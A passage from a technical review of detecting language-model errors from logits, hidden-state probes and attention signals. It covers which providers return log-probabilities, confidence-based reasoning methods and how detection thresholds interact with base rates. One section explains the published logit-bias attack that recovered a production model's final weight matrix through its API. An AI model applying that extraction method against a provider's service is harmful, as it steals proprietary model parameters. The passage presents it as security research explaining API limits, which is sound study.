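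A probe can also have a higher AUROC than an entropy score without being any better at detecting confident errors. Suppose 80% of wrong answers have spread-out distributions and 20% are confident errors. If an entropy score ranks the spread-out errors above right answers 80% of the time and the confident ones 30% of the time, its AUROC is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70. A probe that ranks the spread-out errors above right answers 95% of the time, and the confident ones still 30% of the time, has an AUROC of 0.82.

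The main results of the probe experiments above pool errors of all levels of confidence. A direct test would use only answers with a probability above, say, 0.9 and measure how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones. Ahdritz and colleagues' probe did well in a similar test on tokens from a narrow range of entropy, but their labels distinguished missing knowledge from open-ended text, not false statements from true ones.

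### Combining logits with other internal signals

Attention weights, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones, are another internal signal besides hidden states. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) combines them with the log-probabilities of the most probable tokens. For each token, its uncertainty head uses the attention weights on the preceding one to five tokens, taken from every part of the network. A small transformer processes these features and scores each factual claim.

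They trained the head on biographies written by Mistral 7B, with labels from GPT-4o, and tested it on biographies and seven other subjects, including cities, films and books. The table shows areas under the precision-recall curve for detecting false claims. The last column is the mean over the seven other subjects.

| Detector | Input | Biographies | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | None | 0.291 | 0.153 |
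| Highest token entropy | Output distribution | 0.416 | 0.244 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Output distribution and NLI model | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.536 | 0.352 |
| Uncertainty head | Attention and leading probabilities | 0.660 | 0.443 |

The figures for other subjects are lower partly because a smaller share of the claims there are false, as the random scores show. The uncertainty head beat claim-conditioned probability on all seven and SAPLMA on six.

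Another experiment kept the architecture the same and varied the inputs, tuning each version separately. Hidden states alone scored 0.582, attention alone 0.617, and attention with probabilities 0.642. Adding hidden states to the last combination lowered the score to 0.589. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which began after one to three passes through the training data in versions with hidden states. Extra inputs can therefore make a detector worse when labels are limited. No version used probabilities alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much attention adds to a detector trained on output distributions.

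Logits can also help choose which tokens' hidden states to examine for errors. The detector in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* scores each token's uncertainty with LogTokU's formulas, then combines the hidden states of selected tokens and passes them to a classifier. This consistently worked better than using the uncertainty scores directly, and selecting highly uncertain tokens gave more accurate predictions. The method doesn't need a separate model to locate the answer. In a confident error, though, the most uncertain token may be a filler word, which could direct the classifier away from the false name.

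### Access, labels and new subjects

Activation probes require labels as well as access to the model's internals, and labels for long texts are noisy. In a 50-item check by Obeso and colleagues, a person agreed with the automatic label 84% of the time. When they inserted errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Labels from quiz questions are easy to obtain, but they can't fully replace labels from long answers. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on short answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, no matter how many short examples they were trained on. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers had AUROCs less than 0.05 lower than probes trained on short ones.

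Probes can also judge text from other models. When Obeso and colleagues ran each model's answers through the others, the probes' AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on their own model's answers. This suggests that the probes partly measure whether a statement looks false to the model that reads it, and not only how uncertain the model that wrote it was. A head that Shelmanov and colleagues trained for Gemma on text written by Mistral beat untrained scores, but did substantially worse than one trained on Gemma's own text.

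Results on new subjects are mixed. With the layer fixed in advance, most of the probes that Bhatnagar and colleagues transferred between question sets had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 from the question alone and 0.75 to 0.93 with the answer. This seems to conflict with Yax and colleagues' finding that accuracy tracking works only near the training data. But a probe that had learned only to estimate how concentrated the output distribution is would also transfer well, because concentration is related to accuracy on most subjects, and it would still fail on confident errors.

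Falsehoods learned in training may be undetectable from any internal signal. Yax and colleagues argue that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so both may produce the same activations. If they do, detecting the error requires evidence from outside the model. Bhatnagar and colleagues state that their method can't detect systematic errors from incorrect training data, and Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for models trained on misinformation.

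## Can the signal be used in deployed systems?

A detector based on output probabilities needs a model that returns them. As of December 2026, several leading companies don't supply log-probabilities for their newest models, especially those that reason at length before answering. People who run an open model on their own computers still get the full distribution at every token.

### Which providers return log-probabilities

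According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, developers can request log-probabilities for up to 20 candidates per token. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to drop the request unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so their users can't get log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

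The interface's output can also differ from the documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four GPT-5 models. All four returned the written token's log-probability, but three, including GPT-5.4, gave a server error when the user requested two or more candidates. Another user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. This may be why Pawar and colleagues received only one candidate per token from GPT-5.4.

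Google offered log-probabilities for Gemini models, then withdrew them from the 3.X models. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a Google guide from July 2025, explains how to request them on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that requests to two Gemini 3 models had worked until the day the interface began rejecting them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault. The reply on Google's forum said that the change was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. Neither thread covers Gemini 4.

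xAI's *Chat Completions* lists a maximum of eight candidates, but not for Grok 4.20 or any newer model. The interface ignores such requests without an error message, so a developer has to check that the response contains the data. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets developers call Claude models with OpenAI's software. It also ignores the request and returns an empty field.

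DeepSeek is the main exception. According to its *Chat Completions API*, developers can request up to 20 candidates per token, and the response has separate fields for the log-probabilities of the answer and of the reasoning before it. *Thinking Mode* states that reasoning is on by default and lists the settings that don't work with it, which do not include log-probabilities.

| Provider | Most candidates per token | Models |
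|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off; some older models |
| DeepSeek | 20 | Flash and V4 Pro, including their reasoning |
| Google | 20 | Some Gemini 2.5 models; none of the Gemini 3 models |
| xAI | 8 | Models older than Grok 4.20 |
| Anthropic | None | Claude models, through the OpenAI-compatible layer |

Some of the closed models used in published experiments will soon be unavailable. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. Detectors usually need retraining for each model, so results on these models will be of little direct use to someone who has to switch to a successor.

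Developers also need to handle a placeholder value. When the written token is not among the 20 most likely, OpenAI and DeepSeek report its log-probability as −9999. One such token in a 100-token answer lowers the mean log-probability by about 100, so a detector would flag the answer regardless of its other tokens. It is safer to replace the placeholder with the lowest log-probability in the full list of 20, because the missing token's actual log-probability can't be higher than that.

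Users who get no log-probabilities can run the finished answer through an open model and use that model's log-probabilities instead, as Quevedo and colleagues did. If the provider hides the reasoning, they have to do this without it.

### Why providers limit them

Providers don't explain these limits in their documentation, but research on model theft suggests a reason, which is that complete logits reveal part of the model. The logits are the hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix, so if the hidden state has d numbers, all the logit vectors lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary. Someone who collects more than d complete vectors can find d by calculating how many dimensions they span. With further algebra, they can recover the matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates.

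*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered complete logit vectors through OpenAI's interface. The interface returned only five candidates per token, but it let users add a number to any token's logit. Adding the same large number to the logits of four tokens put them in the list with the usual top token. Subtracting the number afterward gave the true gaps between the four logits and that token's logit, and repeating this with other tokens filled in the rest of the vector.

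Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The models' hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, respectively. They estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

This attack doesn't fully explain why companies have withdrawn log-probabilities altogether, since they could block it by not letting users adjust logits. Another possible reason is that log-probabilities help competitors train imitations, because a list of 20 candidates shows how the model weighs 20 possible next tokens, while the text shows only one. Companies that hide their models' reasoning have a further reason to withhold its log-probabilities, because each list includes the token the model wrote and would reveal the text. That doesn't explain why they also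 withhold log-probabilities for the answer.

### What long reasoning does to the signal

Even with full access, the distribution at the answer is less informative after long reasoning. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24, writing out its working. In seven runs out of ten it gets the correct answer, 408, and in the other three it makes a mistake and gets 398. In every run, it then assigns a probability of 0.99 to its own result when stating it.

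The entropy at the answer token is 0.06 in every run, including the three wrong ones. Across all the runs, however, 408 has a probability of only 0.70, and the entropy of the answer is 0.61. For an answer A and reasoning R, the two quantities are related by

H(A) = H(A | R) + I(A; R)

where H(A) is the entropy of the answer over all possible runs, and H(A | R) is its average entropy once the reasoning is fixed. The last term, I(A; R), is the mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on which reasoning the model happened to write. Here it is about 0.56, or roughly nine tenths of the total. The answer tokens of a single run reveal almost none of it.

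When the model's reasoning ends in 398, "398" is the most likely next token, so the low entropy at the answer token is not a calibration failure. The token's probability measures how well the answer follows from the reasoning, and it can be high even when both are wrong.

The doubt may still be visible at the earlier step where the model made the mistake, but averaging over the whole chain of reasoning tends to hide it. If 200 doubtful tokens in a chain of 10,000 have a mean surprisal of 1.5 and the rest have a mean of 0.2, the overall mean is 0.23. Ou and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since on TriviaQA reasoning lowered the AUROC of perplexity but raised that of agreement between sampled answers.

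### Reading confidence along the reasoning

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) is the best-known attempt to find such local drops in confidence. Its method, DeepConf, generates many chains of reasoning for the same question and scores each by its least confident stretches. It then discards the lowest-scoring chains and chooses the answer by a weighted vote among the rest, with more confident chains counting for more.

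On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the open model GPT-OSS-120B answered 91.8% of them correctly with a single chain of reasoning. A simple majority vote over 512 chains raised this to 97.0%, and DeepConf, which also uses confidence, raised it to 99.9%. Most of the gain came from voting, and using confidence added 2.9 points, which is less than one problem out of 30.

A second version of the method saves computation. The model first completes 16 chains to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any later chain as soon as its average confidence over a stretch of tokens falls below that threshold. This cut generated tokens by up to 84.7% compared with completing all 512 chains.

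These results show that a model's confidence during its reasoning helps to choose between several attempts at the same question. Detecting unreliable statements is harder because a detector has to compare answers to different questions. A correct solution to a hard problem may contain more low-confidence stretches than a wrong solution to an easy one.

DeepConf needs the log-probabilities of the reasoning tokens. These are available to users of open models and, according to DeepSeek's documentation, to DeepSeek's customers, but not to users of GPT-6 Astra.

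### Running costs

The detectors take very little computation to run. Bar-Shalom and colleagues timed LOS-Net, which has about a million parameters, at about a hundred-thousandth of a second per answer. Because a network's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, LOS-Net needs about 1/8,000 of the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model for the same text. Sampling ten extra answers from that model would take about 80,000 times as much computation as running LOS-Net once.

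Bhatnagar and colleagues estimate that their hidden-state probe takes less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate one token. This is consistent with the size of their smallest probes, which have 3 million parameters, or 0.04% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Their largest probes have 37 million, or about 0.5%, which is still negligible.

Long reasoning greatly increases the compute needed for sampling. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 20-token answer, ten more samples require about 100,000 extra tokens. Keeping the reasoning and resampling only the answer would take far fewer tokens but would be nearly useless, because the model would almost always repeat its conclusion. In the multiplication example, ten answers resampled after the wrong working would all be 398 about 90% of the time.

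A trained detector needs labelled answers. First-token confidence and semantic entropy don't, but semantic entropy requires generating extra answers to each question. Semantic entropy may therefore be cheaper than a trained detector for a system that handles few questions.

### What a system can do with a doubtful answer

#### Withholding it

The simplest response to a high uncertainty score is to give no answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA with their probe, using only the hidden states of the question. Qwen2.5 7B answered 85.7% of the questions correctly, and refusing those with the lowest confidence substantially raised its accuracy on the rest. But the system then also withholds correct answers, about half of them in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

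#### Looking up more information

Zhou and colleagues used uncertainty to decide how much of a long document a model should read. Their system, UT-ACA, divides the document into blocks of 16 tokens and retrieves the ones most relevant to the next token. The model writes a token, and if a detector rates "hallucinated" or "unknown" as more likely than "correct", the system deletes the token, retrieves more blocks and tries again. It reduces the number of blocks after each token it accepts.

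The table compares UT-ACA with a system that always reads the same number of blocks, on 120 short biographies of invented people. The two UT-ACA rows differ in how quickly the system reduces the number of blocks it reads.

| Method | Mean document tokens read per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always two blocks | 32 | 91.4% |
| Always three blocks | 48 | 99.8% |
| UT-ACA, drops to one block at once | 25 | 96.6% |
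| UT-ACA, drops one block at a time | 29 | 99.1% |

The slower version of UT-ACA read slightly less than the two-block system and made about a ninth as many errors. This is good evidence that extra information helps most when a system requests it at the right moment. But UT-ACA's detector relies mainly on hidden states, so a developer who can see only log-probabilities should not expect similar results.

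#### Passing the question to a stronger model

A cheap model can answer most questions and leave the doubtful ones to a stronger, more expensive model. Bhatnagar and colleagues built a system in which the cheap model begins its answer while a probe estimates how risky the question is. If the risk is high, the system drops the answer and calls the stronger model. This delays the call by less than the time needed to generate one token. They report that the system improved correctness without slowing responses.

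Output probabilities can't give a warning before the model begins its answer, because they describe the answer and not the question. With short answers, first-token confidence is available almost that early, as soon as the model reaches the first word of its answer. HALT requires the complete text.

#### Marking doubtful words

An interface can also show the whole answer and highlight the parts that need checking. This suits long texts, where one false date is a poor reason to withhold a page of correct information. In Obeso and colleagues' test on long answers, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, highlighting words by entropy would have missed most of the invented names, dates and citations, but using their linear probe would have caught more than half.

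### Thresholds and base rates

All of these uses need a threshold, and how well a threshold works depends on how often the model is wrong. For example, a detector might flag 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 400 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so 80% of its flags are right. If only a tenth are wrong, it flags 80 wrong answers and 180 correct ones, so only 31% of its flags are right.

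| Share of answers that are wrong | Flags per 1,000 answers | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 320 | 50% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 260 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 230 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 206 | 3.9% | 0.3% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and its AUROC would be the same. A flag always multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.80/0.20, or 4. The odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1 when half the answers are wrong, and from 1:9 to 4:9 when a tenth are wrong.

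Many published tests use balanced data or questions that small models often get wrong, so their precision figures will be too high for a system that is usually right. The error rate can be uncertain even for a single model and dataset. Gabriel and Wang found that Qwen2.5 7B was wrong on 48% of their TriviaQA questions, while Bhatnagar and colleagues' figure implies 14%. The two studies used different questions, prompts and labels. In the example, 79% of the detector's flags would be correct at the higher error rate and 40% at the lower one.

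Raising the threshold makes flags more reliable but misses more errors. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. The detector in the example then has an AUROC of about 0.88, which is better than most results with output probabilities. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, a threshold high enough for 80% of the flagged answers to be errors would catch only about 19% of all errors. With an AUROC of 0.72, close to GURI's average on GPT-4.1, a detector that flagged 20% of correct answers would catch only about half of the errors.

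Low precision is acceptable when checking an answer costs much less than missing an error. Suppose that a check costs 1 unit and always reveals any error, while a missed error costs 20. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Check nothing | Check everything | Check flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 660 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 430 |
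| 1% | 200 | 1,000 | 246 |

When a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, the detector is well worth using, even though more than two thirds of the answers it flags are correct. At 1%, checking the flagged answers is worse than checking none. A detector that is worthwhile for one model can therefore stop being so when a more accurate model replaces it, though a higher threshold might make it worthwhile again.

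Developers therefore need to set the threshold using labelled answers from their own system, with its real mix of questions. This is harder with accurate models because they make few errors to measure. If 10% of 1,000 labelled answers are wrong, a measured catch rate of 80% of those errors has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence. If 1% are wrong, the estimate is based on only ten errors, and the margin is about 25 points.
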